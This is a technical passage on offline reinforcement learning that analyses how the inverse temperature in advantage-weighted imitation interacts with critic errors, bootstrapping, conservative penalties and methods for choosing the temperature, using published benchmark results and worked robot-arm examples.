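where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights grow linearly with the value, like the q = 0 weights that maximise the average advantage at a given effective sample size. In the twisting example, this policy's true return peaks at 1.87, compared with 1.50 for the exponential. It still gets worse in the end, falling to 0.97 at β = 50.

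One proposed method adds some KL divergence to the penalty, which keeps every supported action's probability above zero. No action's probability can then grow by much more than a factor of 1 + βR, where R is the range of the rewards. Exponential weighting allows growth by a factor of up to e^(βR). With R = 3 and β = 5, these limits are about 16 and about 3 million, respectively.

They prove that with a suitable β, the learned policy's shortfall relative to any other policy π* grows with √(C*/n), where C* is the coverage coefficient of π* and n is the number of examples. For KL-regularised methods, the comparable guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy the learner could have chosen. The proof assumes single-decision tasks, human comparisons that follow a standard statistical model, and a learner that can represent the ideal policy and keeps its implied rewards within bounds. The best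 β also depends on the coverage of a policy that is not yet known.

One of Huang and colleagues' examples resembles the twisting case. Half the data show a safe action worth 0.5. Two rare actions, each with probability 1/(2n), are worth 1 and 0, and all other actions are worth 0. A log of n examples often contains neither rare action, so the learner may swap their values and overrate the worthless one. At β = 2 ln n, the exponential policy gives this overrated action as much probability as the safe one. The chi-squared policy can use β = √n, which is much larger when n is large, and still give the overrated action a probability of only about 1/√n. A lower β would fix the exponential policy in this example, but they use a more elaborate one to show that in general no setting does.

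*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides some experimental support. It compared the chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments where policies trained without any penalty exploited errors in the reward, and reports that chi-squared generally did as well as KL or better.

### Observed returns reward luck

The errors in the exponent depend on how the learner estimates the values. AWR uses logged returns, so luck in a return directly affects the weight. In an example from Wang, Novikov and colleagues, the data contain a gamble that returns 0 or 1 twice as often as an action that always returns 0.9, and AWR gives the gamble the higher probability at every temperature. Its best result is at β = 2.2, where the ideal weighted policy still gambles 58% of the time and earns 0.67, barely more than the behaviour policy's 0.63.

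The reason is that exponentiating before averaging favours spread. An action's average weight corresponds to a value of

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where R is the return after the action. If the returns are normal with mean Q and variance s², this equals Q + βs²/2. The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, and it grows with β. With s = 1 and β = 3, an action gets a bonus of 1.5 just for having uncertain results. For the gamble, the formula gives 0.62 at β = 1 and passes 0.9 at β = 6.9, so beyond that point AWR would prefer the gamble even if both actions were equally common.

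When outcomes are nearly deterministic, the bonus almost vanishes, which may partly explain why AWR does well on simulated robots. Observed returns also have the advantage that an error in one state's estimate doesn't spread to other states.

### How bootstrapping feeds errors back

A critic that predicts the average return avoids the bonus for luck. The usual way to train one is *bootstrapping*, which moves Q(s,a) towards the target

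y = r + γQ(s′,a′),

where s′ is the recorded next state. The critic's own estimate stands in for the rewards that come later. The choice of a′ matters a great deal. In CRR it comes from the current policy, and the same goes for AWAC, which Wang, Novikov and colleagues describe as equivalent to the exponential version of CRR.

Errors can then grow in a loop:

1. In state s′, the policy proposes an action that the log lacks, such as one that lies between two groups of recorded actions.
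2. The critic has never trained on that action, and overrates it.
3. The target passes the overestimate, multiplied by γ, to the recorded action that led to s′.
4. That recorded action now has a larger advantage, so its weight exp(βA) grows and the policy imitates it more.
5. The policy changes in similar states too, and the next round of targets uses its new choices.

The weighted loss restricts which actions the policy imitates, but not which actions the critic has to evaluate. Small critic errors can add up to large ones. Suppose that in every state the critic overrates the policy's choice by 0.1 more than it overrates recorded actions. The error B for recorded actions then satisfies B = γ(B + 0.1), which gives a B of about 3.2 for the LEGO arm's γ of 0.97.

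Taking the highest-valued action as a′, as ordinary Q-learning does, makes critic errors worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that maximisation selects the most optimistic error and bootstrapping then propagates it. A larger β brings the policy closer to always choosing the highest-valued action.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, describe the loop in a useful way. Let ε(s,a) be the error that the critic makes in fitting one step's target. If these errors are the same for every policy, the learned value is

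Q̂^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) + E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …],

where ε₀, ε₁ and so on are the errors at the successive states and actions that π would visit. The errors act as an extra reward. Each round of improvement makes the policy better at collecting that reward, which is largest where the data are thin. The assumption is a simplification, but the errors should at least be similar from round to round, because the log never changes and each new critic starts from the previous one.

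Their illustration is a grid world with one good square, which always gives a reward of 1, and many bad ones, whose rewards average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. In 100 recorded attempts, a few bad squares happened to look good. The policy performed best after one round of improvement. Further rounds spread the overestimated values of these squares across the grid.

They also looked for the effect on a simulated running robot, where the critic overestimated the values of its own policies during training. Critics trained from scratch on separate data didn't have this bias, although their squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the data. This supports the idea that reusing one log and moving away from the data each cause part of the problem. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound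 on the critic's training loss that grows with the squared distance between the two policies. The bound must depend on limits to what the critic can represent, because a flexible enough critic could match its targets exactly for any policy when outcomes are deterministic.

Weighting the critic too heavily can severely reduce benchmark scores. Choi and colleagues tested TD3+BC, which trains the policy to raise the critic's value while penalising its squared distance from the recorded actions. They varied the weight on the critic's value, which plays a role similar to β. The average score over nine simulated robot datasets was 66.6 at low weights, 41.9 at medium weights and 19.3 at high weights. The critic's targets also depended on the policy, so these scores reflect both over-optimisation of a given critic and the feedback loop between policy and critic.

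Weighted imitation can also drift from the data. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained three policies from the same starting point and marked out a region that should contain 95% of a clone's actions. The clone left this region 6.8% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a policy trained to maximise Q with a penalty for leaving the data and 31.3% for one trained with CRR's weights. The critic gave higher advantages to the CRR policy's actions outside the region than to those inside. We would expect this if the policy were following the critic's errors, but it isn't proof, because exponential weighting is supposed to favour rare recorded actions with high values, and some of those also lie outside the region.

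### Valuing only the behaviour policy

The simplest way to break the loop is to take a′ from the log. The critic then minimises

E[(r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))²],

where a′ is the action that the behaviour policy actually took next. This teaches the critic the value of the behaviour policy, and no unrecorded action enters the calculation. A *one-step* method trains such a critic, improves the policy once and stops.

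Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared this with a multi-step version, which repeats the whole procedure several times, and an iterative version, which alternates between tiny updates to the critic and the policy. All three maximise the critic's value minus a penalty on KL(π‖μ). The exact solution is π_β, although none of the three versions fits it by weighted imitation. In the table, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and a score of 100 is about expert level.

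| Data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One step of policy improvement was usually enough, except on random data, where the behaviour policy's values are a poor estimate of what a good policy could achieve and broad coverage keeps the critic's errors small. On HalfCheetah, mixing in a little medium data was enough to make the one-step method perform better than taking more steps.

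With exponential weights, the one-step method scored 94.1 on data that a Hopper policy collected during training, compared with 48.6 for the best quoted result from earlier iterative methods. On random HalfCheetah data, it scored 3.7, compared with 35.4 for the best iterative result. Each method's settings were chosen by running policies in the simulator, which inflates every method's scores to some degree.

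The one-step method was also less sensitive to the strength of the penalty and usually did best with a weaker one. A weaker penalty means a larger β, so it seems that a policy can favour high-valued actions more strongly without doing worse when its critic is trained without the feedback loop.

The drawback is that the values assume the arm will go back to its old behaviour after one step. This matters most when a good attempt has to combine pieces of several mediocre ones. Kostrikov and colleagues report that one-step methods do very poorly on maze tasks that require this.

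### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov and colleagues wanted a critic that looks several decisions ahead without evaluating unrecorded actions. Their method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), estimates a value near the top of the recorded actions' range in each state rather than the average. It does this with an *expectile*, which is like a mean except that errors on one side count more. The loss for a difference u is

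L_τ(u) = τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative.

At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean, and as τ approaches 1 it approaches the maximum. IQL fits V and Q by minimising two losses over the log:

- E[L_τ(Q(s,a) − V(s))] for the state value.
- E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))²] for the action value.

It then fits the policy by weighted imitation, with weights exp(β(Q − V)).

For the misplaced brick, where pressing has a probability of 0.8 and a value of 2 and sliding has a probability of 0.2 and a value of 6, the expectile solves

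τ × 0.2 × (6 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.8 × (V − 2).

This gives V = 2.8 at τ = 0.5, 4.8 at τ = 0.9 and 5.8 at τ = 0.99. The critic's estimate can therefore be based on the arm sliding next time, even though the behaviour policy usually presses.

IQL fixes a failure of one-step values. In the earlier example, action A has a certain return of 1. The behaviour policy averages only 0.9 after action B, although a better second choice would bring 1.8, so a large β picks A when it uses one-step values. With τ = 0.9, IQL values B at 1.62, and a large β picks B.

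Kostrikov and colleagues keep a separate V because applying the expectile directly to r + γQ(s′,a′) would reward lucky outcomes as well as good choices. For example, the gamble on 0 or 1 has an expectile of exactly 0.9 at τ = 0.9, the same as the sure payment, and at any higher τ it would look better. In IQL, the squared error for Q averages over outcomes and gives the gamble its true value of 0.5, so the expectile only compares actions. *Taming OOD Actions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and Zhao, 2025) uses a version that fits V directly to r + γV(s′), and proves that as τ approaches 1, the learned value assumes the luckiest next state as well as the best action. This value is correct when outcomes are deterministic, and the paper's best results came with τ between 0.6 and 0.8.

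A higher V also affects the policy's loss, where subtracting V replaces dividing by Z(s). For the brick at β = 1, Z(s) is 5.3 times exp(βV) if V is the average and 0.73 times exp(βV) if V is the expectile at τ = 0.9, so the expectile gives a much better match. This is partly a coincidence, because users set τ and β separately.

### What an in-sample critic prevents

IQL and one-step methods have *in-sample* critics, meaning that training never evaluates an action outside the data. The policy has no influence on the critic, which removes the loop in which the policy selects an overrated action and critic updates spread the error to earlier states. This separation also makes β easier to study because, as Choi and colleagues point out, with IQL one can change how the policy is fitted without changing how the values are learned.

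An in-sample critic can still be wrong about the actions in the log, which are the ones weighted imitation uses. If the log contains only one twist of the brick, and it happened to turn out well, IQL's critic will fit the lucky result, and the exponent will magnify it as in the worked case. Averaging over outcomes requires several of them, so with continuous states it depends on the critic giving similar records similar values. A critic flexible enough to memorise each record would overvalue lucky actions, as AWR does.

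The expectile also favors overestimated actions. Suppose all the recorded actions in a state are equally good, but the estimates of their values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. At τ = 0.9, V is then too high by 0.086. Bootstrapping propagates this error, and if it occurred in every state, the total at γ = 0.97 would be 0.086/0.03, or about 2.9. A high τ in the critic therefore carries some of the same risk as a high β in the policy.

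Even after in-sample training, the fitted policy can produce actions that are not in the dataset, and the critic never evaluates them. If the robot instead samples several actions and uses the critic to choose among them, as CRR does at test time, the critic is again evaluating actions it may never have trained on.

### Making the critic more cautious

Lowering the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data can reduce the harm from overrated ones. In the twisting example, suppose the data contain 100 records, with 70 presses, 29 slides and one twist. Subtracting 2/√N from each estimate, where N is the number of records of that action, gives 0.76 for pressing, 1.63 for sliding and 1.00 for twisting. At β = 5 the policy then slides 97% of the time, and the true return is 1.97, compared with 0.33 without the subtraction.

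Caution lowers the return when the critic is right. If twisting is worth 3, the unadjusted policy earns 2.83 and the cautious one earns 1.97. We can't tell from the log whether the critic is right.

Counting doesn't work for continuous actions, so many methods train several critics and use the lowest estimate. IQL uses two. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the minimum is too low by 0.56s on average. The reduction is small for common actions, where the critics agree, and large for rare ones. But both critics learn from the same log, so if the only recorded twist was lucky, both may value it at 3, and the minimum is still 3. Extra critics also take more computation.

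*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) chooses actions with lower uncertainty for the bootstrapping target, so that less error enters the critic. Like other uncertainty-based methods, it depends on a good uncertainty estimate.

Another approach is to add a penalty to the critic's loss. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds

α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions),

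which pushes down the value of whatever the policy proposes and raises the value of what the log contains. *RankQ* (2026) objects that this prefers recorded actions even when they are worse than the policy's, which is a particular problem if the log is full of failures. For weighted imitation there is a further limitation. The weights depend only on recorded actions, so a penalty on other actions can help only indirectly, through the bootstrapping targets.

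Strengthening the penalty helps only up to a point. Lin and colleagues varied CQL's penalty weight, α, on a task with two cubes. The policy left the clone's region least often at α = 2, but succeeded most often at α = 10, and success fell at higher settings. They suggest that a very strong penalty compresses the values until good and bad actions get nearly the same value. Shrinking the gaps between values has the same effect on an exponentially weighted policy as lowering β by the same factor, so anyone who changes the penalty has to choose β again.

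More recent penalties try to be selective. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first train a generative model that estimates the probability density μ̂(a|s) of the recorded behaviour. They then lower the value of the policy's actions in proportion to

w(s,a) = max(0, 1 − μ̂(a|s)/κ),

where κ is a threshold. Actions with a density above κ get no penalty, and the penalty grows as the density falls to zero. In the tabular case they prove that this leaves the values of well-supported actions unbiased, whereas they note that CQL distorts values even within the data.

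The method needs an accurate density model, and the threshold κ determines which actions count as well supported. One of the two options sets κ to the lowest density of any action in the log, which exempts every recorded action from the penalty, including the single lucky twist. The other adapts κ to each training batch. This can penalise rare recorded actions, but it will also penalise some good ones.

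Chen, Yan and Zhao try to distinguish good unrecorded actions from bad ones. Their method, ADAC, learns a model that predicts the next state after any action. It samples 25 actions like those in the log and compares the value of the next state after the policy's action with a chosen quantile of the next-state values after those 25. If the policy's action leads to a value above that quantile, ADAC raises the action's value in the bootstrapping target, and otherwise lowers it. Chen, Yan and Zhao prove that the adjustment changes the final values by at most 2λr_max/(1 − γ)², where λ is the strength of the adjustment and r_max is the largest reward. This limit is loose, because with the LEGO arm's rewards and discount factor it is about 22,000λ, while no true value can exceed 10. The next-state model is trained on the same log, so it is least reliable for the unrecorded actions that ADAC uses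 it to evaluate.

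## Choosing the inverse temperature

The best β depends on how accurate the critic is, how widely the advantages vary and how much data the log holds. Nobody knows these exactly beforehand, so researchers mostly try a few values and keep the one that works best.

### Published settings

The table lists the published values for four well-known methods, all converted to inverse temperatures. The last column gives ln(cap)/β, the advantage at which a record's weight reaches its cap.

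| Method and tasks | β | Cap on the weight | Advantage at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWR | 20 | 20 | 0.15 |
| CRR, exponential version | 1 | 20 | 3.0 |
| AWAC, locomotion | 1 | varies | – |
| AWAC, hand manipulation | 3.3 | varies | – |
| IQL, locomotion | 3 | 100 | 1.5 |
| IQL, ant mazes | 10 | 100 | 0.46 |
| IQL, hand manipulation and kitchen tasks | 0.5 | 100 | 9.2 |

(AWAC has no single limit. Grigsby and Qi (2021), in *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets*, note that its code offers several ways of normalising.)

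AWR's β is 20 times CRR's, but β has units of 1/reward, so comparing how aggressively they weight actions requires knowing the reward scale. If placing a LEGO brick gave a reward of 0.5 instead of 10, β = 20 would produce the same weights as β = 1 does with the larger reward.

The methods also differ in how they estimate advantages and scale rewards. AWR uses observed returns, which vary more than a critic's estimates because they include chance outcomes that a critic averages out. IQL rescales the locomotion rewards by the gap between the best and worst returns in the dataset before applying β = 3. Reusing a published β therefore reproduces the original setting only if the reward scale and advantage estimate are also the same.

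### Nine filters on three tasks

To see how much these choices matter, Grigsby and Qi tested one learner with nine versions of the exponential weight, pairing each of three ways of handling the advantages' scale with three values of β. "Clip" limits the advantages to a safe range, and "Norm" normalises them. PopArt standardises the critic's outputs, which puts the advantages on a standard scale too. Each log mixes data from a partly trained policy with expert data. The table gives the returns, and its last row gives the best result the benchmark's creators had reported for any method.

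| Filter | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip, β = 0.5 | 4,138 | 3,577 | 7,942 |
| Clip, β = 1 | 4,203 | 3,575 | 6,109 |
| Clip, β = 3 | 4,446 | 3,326 | 10,280 |
| Norm, β = 1 | 1,281 | 458 | 4,252 |
| Norm, β = 10 | 899 | 250 | 4,135 |
| Norm, β = 100 | 639 | 393 | 4,091 |
| PopArt, β = 3 | 1,046 | 3,622 | 5,158 |
| PopArt, β = 5 | 1,817 | 3,496 | 3,575 |
| PopArt, β = 10 | 4,509 | 26 | 3,852 |
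| Benchmark reference | 3,747 | 3,621 | 7,750 |

With PopArt on Hopper, β = 3 gave the best return of all nine filters and β = 10 gave the worst, a near-total failure. On Walker2d, raising β from 3 to 10 moved PopArt from seventh place to first. Grigsby and Qi found very little correlation between a filter's rank on one task and its rank on another, and they used a binary filter for the rest of their experiments. The rank correlations in the table are 0.02 between Walker2d and Hopper, 0.27 between Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and 0.53 between Hopper and HalfCheetah, where 1 would mean an identical order.

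Apart from PopArt, the treatment of scale affected the return much more than β did. Every Clip filter beat every Norm filter on all three tasks. Among the Clip filters, a sixfold change in β changed the return by only about 7% on Walker2d and Hopper, and a hundredfold change hardly mattered for Norm on HalfCheetah. The table has one number per setting and no measure of spread, so luck in training may account for some of the differences.

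### Sweeps that found little effect

Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran AWR at its published temperature of 0.05 and at CRR's temperature of 1, which correspond to β = 20 and β = 1. Their 15 logs covered three simulated robots and five grades of data, from random to expert, with four random seeds for each. Neither setting clearly did better, and they concluded that the temperature has "little to no impact on performance". (A computing fault cut some of the runs short, and they didn't repeat them.)

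In other sweeps, too, β had little effect. *State Advantage Weighting for Offline RL* (2022) tried values of β from 0.5 to 10 on two logs and found that its method was insensitive to β and that the critic's expectile made more difference. In the 2026 study with 64 settings per learner, β never explained more than 7% of the variation in success.

### Why the sweeps disagree

A cap on the weights can hide the effect of β. Suppose the advantages are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the cap is 20, as in the AWR comparison. The table gives the weighted average advantage, in units of σ, and the effective sample size as a fraction of the logged dataset.

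| σ | β = 1: average advantage | β = 1: ESS | β = 20: average advantage | β = 20: ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10σ | 99% | 1.26σ | 29% |
| 1 | 0.98σ | 40% | 0.86σ | 47% |
| 10 | 0.92σ | 44% | 0.80σ | 50% |

When σ is 1 or more, the twentyfold increase in β makes the weighting slightly weaker, because the weights of most above-average actions are then at the cap. The robots in this comparison can earn returns in the thousands, so σ is probably well above 1. If so, the two settings gave almost the same weights, and their similar results provide little evidence about the effect of β without a cap.

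Grigsby and Qi mention the same effect in a footnote. Their code also clips the exponential weights, so a large β approximates a binary filter that gives nearly all the good actions the same large weight. Its size hardly matters, because optimisers with adaptive step sizes cancel any factor common to all the weights. This would explain why Norm gave similar results at β = 10 and β = 100, but not why PopArt collapsed on Hopper, where the code also clipped the weights.

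Normalisation doesn't explain the disagreement either. Norm and PopArt both standardise the scale, but Norm's results varied little and were mostly poor, while PopArt's ranged from the best in the column to the worst.

Data quality is a more plausible explanation for the difference. When a log mixes two policies, weighting with β can separate their actions, whereas no value of β helps much when the log is purely expert. All three of Grigsby and Qi's logs were mixtures. But the AWR comparison found little effect on any grade of data, so quality can explain only part of the difference.

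Data quality does affect how selective a policy should be. Blondé and colleagues added CQL's penalty to CRR to tie the policy more closely to the data. Returns rose on three of the higher-quality logs and fell on the other 12. Grigsby and Qi made a binary filter more selective by sampling records in proportion to their advantages. On a log where other records outnumbered expert ones by almost 65 to 1, this raised a simulated walker's score from 502 to 828. On a log of only good and expert data, it lowered a reaching arm's score from 451 to 137, although those scores varied widely between seeds.

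The critic is the most plausible remaining difference. AWR estimates advantages from observed returns, so β can't affect the accuracy of the returns it learns from. Grigsby and Qi's critic bootstraps from the current policy's actions, so changing β also changes the critic's targets, and errors can feed back into those targets and grow. Hopper's return of 26 looks more like the result of such a breakdown than of a poor choice of records to imitate, since plain cloning reaches about half of expert level on a later version of the same log. Separating these explanations would require a sweep over β with a fixed critic and no cap.

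### Solving for a KL limit

A learner with a fixed log can also solve for β from a KL limit, as MPO does. For n records with advantages Aᵢ, let

pᵢ = exp(βAᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βAⱼ)

be record i's share of the total weight. Then β is the solution of

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(npᵢ) = ε.

The left-hand side is the KL divergence of the weighted log from the unweighted one. It is zero at β = 0 and rises with β, so we can solve for β by bisection. For the 100 records of the misplaced brick, a limit of ε = 0.5 gives β = 0.51 and a 66% chance of sliding. This β adjusts automatically to the reward scale.

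When the advantages are normally distributed, the equation has an explicit solution, β = √(2ε)/σ. Choosing ε then amounts to choosing an effective sample size, and a limit of 0.5 keeps 37% of the log. (Because the equation pools records from different states, it also counts any shift of weight between states.)

However, the equation uses up the allowed divergence whether or not the differences between actions are real. Suppose all the actions are equally good and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.01. A limit of ε = 0.5 then gives β = 100, and the policy follows noise. A ceiling on β prevents this but brings back the dependence on reward scale. The user still has to choose ε, although a good ε is more likely than a good β to work on another task.

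### Normalising the advantages

Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation and keeping β fixed has much the same effect as a KL limit. If the advantages are normally distributed, setting β to k after normalisation is equivalent to a KL limit of k²/2.

*AWLS* has the most direct test, which compares raw advantages with advantages rescaled to the range 0 to 1, using the same kind of policy on four simulated hand-manipulation tasks. The table gives approximate success rates, averaged over the tasks and three seeds.

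| Advantages | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 59.5% | 61.5% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Raw | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45.0% | 37.0% |

Success hardly changes between β = 1 and β = 10 when the advantages are rescaled, but with raw advantages it is lower throughout and falls at high β. However, if the raw advantages are much larger than 1, even β = 1 weights high-advantage actions heavily. A sweep that included smaller values, such as 0.1, might have closed some of the gap.

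This contrasts with the poor results for Norm, so the way of normalising matters. Normalising is difficult partly because advantages are often lopsided. Grigsby and Qi found that the critic typically gave negative advantages to more than half of a log, and in some cases to 90%. Two logs can have the same standard deviation while one has far more extreme high advantages, and the same β would give that log a much smaller effective sample size. But the distribution of advantages changed little after the first few thousand training steps, so a running estimate of the scale should settle early.

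### Adjusting the strength during training

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *ACTIVE*, let the strength of imitation vary as training proceeds. Their policy minimises

−E[Q(s,a)] − c × E[w(s,a′) ln π(a′|s)],

where a is the policy's own action, a′ is a recorded one and w is an exponential advantage weight. The coefficient c (which they write as β) balances following the critic against weighted imitation. The user sets a target for the average log-likelihood of the recorded actions. If the policy falls below the target, c rises and pulls it back towards the data, and if the policy is above the target, c falls. The inverse temperature inside w stays at 1, so c does a job similar to that of 1/β without changing the exponent.

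On nine locomotion logs, ACTIVE raised the average score from 76.5 to 83.1 when its critic used IQL's value loss, and from 77.8 to 86.0 with a related loss called SQL. Scores fell on some logs, including from 98.7 to 89.2 on Hopper's medium-expert data with the IQL loss, and from 49.6 to 43.8 on one of the mazes with the SQL loss.

ACTIVE also replaces the single state-value network with an ensemble, so the adjustment of c doesn't account for all of the gain. When Chen and colleagues tested the two changes separately, the adjustment helped mainly on locomotion logs from mediocre policies, and the ensemble helped mainly on mazes. The target likelihood is hard to set because the likelihood under the best learnable policy depends on the quality of the log. Chen and colleagues tuned the target, so the method replaces one unknown setting with another. If the target is too high, c keeps growing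 and the method fails safely by turning into ordinary weighted imitation.

Luo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates*, go further and give each state its own coefficient. A small network produces c(s), trained to minimise

E[(ln π(a|s) − C(s)) × c(s)]

over recorded actions. The threshold C(s) is the policy's log-density n standard deviations from its mean action. In states where recorded actions fall outside that range, c(s) rises, and in the others it falls. The range widens during training, so the constraint is tight while the policy is still unreliable and looser later.

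They applied this to TD3+BC and CQL, which don't use exponential weights. Over 12 locomotion logs, the total score rose from 1,001 to 1,117 for TD3+BC and from 1,030 to 1,139 for CQL. Over six mazes, the totals rose from 132 to 276 and from 294 to 407, respectively. Part of the gain comes from applying the constraint only to actions from high-return attempts or with positive advantages. Keeping that selection but using one global coefficient gave lower scores, which supports varying the constraint's strength by state, though not exponential weights specifically.

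A method can also adapt the weights on individual actions while keeping the overall strength of the constraint fixed. *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each recorded action by how close it is to the current policy's action, regardless of its value. The policy then follows the critic while staying near a weighted median of the recorded actions, and a fixed coefficient sets the balance between the two. This method was the best of six on five of nine locomotion logs.

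### A temperature inside the critic

So far, β has appeared only in the weights for the policy. Extreme Q-learning (XQL) also puts it in the critic. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Q-Learning*, describe its loss for the state value, which in terms of the inverse temperature is

E[exp(β(Q − V)) − β(Q − V) − 1],

averaged over recorded actions. The derivative with respect to V is β(1 − exp(β(Q − V))). Setting its average to zero means that exp(β(Q − V)) must average 1 in each state, which gives

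V(s) = (1/β) ln Σₐ μ(a|s) exp(βQ(s,a)) = ln Z(s)/β.

As β grows, this value moves from the average value of the recorded actions towards the value of the best one, so it serves the same purpose as IQL's expectile.

XQL uses the same V in the policy's weights, exp(β(Q − V)). For the misplaced brick at β = 1, V is 4.46, so a press has a weight of 0.085 and a slide has a weight of 4.66. The behaviour policy presses with probability 0.8 and slides with probability 0.2, so the weights average to 1. XQL therefore includes the division by Z(s) that AWR leaves out, as long as V is accurate.

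The exponential makes V hard to learn because the loss gradient grows exponentially as V falls below Q. When V is above Q, the gradient pushes it down with a magnitude of at most β. When V is below Q, the gradient pushes it up with a magnitude of 1.7β at a gap of 1/β and about 22,000β at a gap of 10/β. A single sample with an overestimated Q value can therefore raise V sharply. The target r + γV(s′) passes this increase to earlier states, which raises their Q values and can widen the gap again. In IQL, the gradient grows only in proportion to the gap.

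Even without such jumps, errors in the critic raise V. If the errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the increase is βs²/2. With s = 0.1 and β = 10, that is 0.05 per state, or about 1.7 after bootstrapping with γ = 0.97. XQL uses the same β for the policy and the critic, so raising it to make the policy more selective also makes the critic overestimate more.

A later variant, MXQL, replaces the exponential in the loss with the first few terms of its power series, which grow more slowly. Gao and colleagues report that training can still become unstable, and the user still has to choose the temperature.

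XQL's tuned temperatures vary widely. Converted to inverse temperatures, they are 0.1 for Walker2d's medium data, 0.2 for its replay data and 0.5 for its medium-expert data. For HalfCheetah, the value is 1 for all three kinds of data. Across the hand-manipulation logs, the values range from 0.2 to 2.

### Estimating the temperature from quantiles

Gao and colleagues estimate a temperature T(s) for each state from the data. They assume that V − Q follows a Gumbel distribution with scale T(s). The Gumbel is a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random values. Under this assumption, V(s) is the value that 63% of the recorded actions' Q values fall below. A second value, V̂(s), which estimates the best achievable value, lies 0.577 × T(s) higher, and 83% of the Q values fall below it. Two networks learn these quantiles, and the temperature follows from the gap between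 them:

T(s) = (V̂(s) − V(s)) / 0.577.

The loss for learning a quantile grows only linearly with the error, so the value update no longer contains an exponential. Multiplying the rewards by 10 also multiplies T(s) by 10, which leaves the policy unchanged. In effect, the method normalises the advantages separately in each state. With the method's default settings, the policy's exponent contains 2Q/T(s), so the inverse temperature is 2/T(s).

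The table compares it with three versions of XQL that differ in how much tuning they received.

| Method | Locomotion | Hand manipulation | Ant mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQL, tuned for each log | 83.7 | 40.6 | 83.8 |
| XQL, one temperature per domain | 75.5 | 38.6 | 69.6 |
| XQL, one temperature for everything | 73.6 | 37.8 | 67.3 |
| Quantile Q-learning, one setting for everything | 85.6 | 48.3 | 84.9 |

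XQL scored about 10 points lower on locomotion and 16 lower on the mazes with one fixed temperature than with a temperature tuned for each dataset, though the maze average covers only two datasets. Quantile Q-learning matched or beat the tuned version of XQL without tuning for each dataset, but it takes about 1.6 times as long to train.

Quantile Q-learning's performance may not come entirely from its estimated temperature. The method also trains its value networks on the policy's own actions in the next state, with a conservative target, and removing either this training or the conservatism lowered the scores. On a simulated running robot with safety constraints, it scored 60, below both a tuned XQL at 66 and the data itself at 74.

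The policy loss still has a strength setting, ζ. Raising it from 0.25 to 4 lowers the inverse temperature from 5/T(s) to 1.25/T(s), and on three logs this changed the scores by at most 2.5 points. The sweep in *AWLS*, which also used normalised advantages, was similarly flat.

The Gumbel assumption is questionable because the spread of Q values in a state depends on which actions the behaviour policy tried as well as on the critic's errors. In the brick example, the 63% quantile is 2 and the 83% quantile is 6, so T is 6.9 and the inverse temperature is 0.29. If the behaviour policy pressed 85% of the time instead of 80%, both quantiles would be 2 and T would be zero. The method's minimum temperature of 0.1 would then apply, giving an inverse temperature of 20. Continuous actions and smooth networks should make such jumps rarer, but the estimate still depends on just two points of the distribution.

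Gao and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the critic's errors in matching its targets should follow a logistic distribution. The logistic distribution fit the errors better than a normal distribution did on all four logs they tested. But the errors on Walker2d's medium data had a kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outliers are) of about 99, compared with 4.2 for a logistic distribution.

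### Choosing β without running the policy

Researchers usually choose β by training several policies and running them in a simulator. Someone with only a log of patients' treatments can't test policies this way. Blondé and colleagues evaluated their policies in a simulator and described purely offline evaluation as an open question.

The obvious offline scores all have problems:

- The critic's estimated return always rises with β when the critic is fixed, so it would select the largest value on offer.
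- The likelihood of held-out recorded actions rewards copying, so it favours β = 0.
- Reweighting whole recorded attempts by how likely the new policy is to produce them gives a fair estimate if μ is known, but the weights multiply over time. If each step on its own keeps an effective sample size of 90%, and the steps are independent, 150 steps keep 0.9¹⁵⁰, or about one ten-millionth. The LEGO log has 500 attempts.
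- A fresh critic trained to evaluate each candidate policy avoids this multiplication. But it learns from the same log, and its errors are likely to be largest for the policies that have moved furthest from the data.

The effective sample size and the KL divergence are easy to compute offline. They can rule out settings that leave only a handful of records with meaningful weight, but they can't identify the best remaining setting. In the 2026 sensitivity study, more concentrated weights were associated with better results for some learners and worse results for others.

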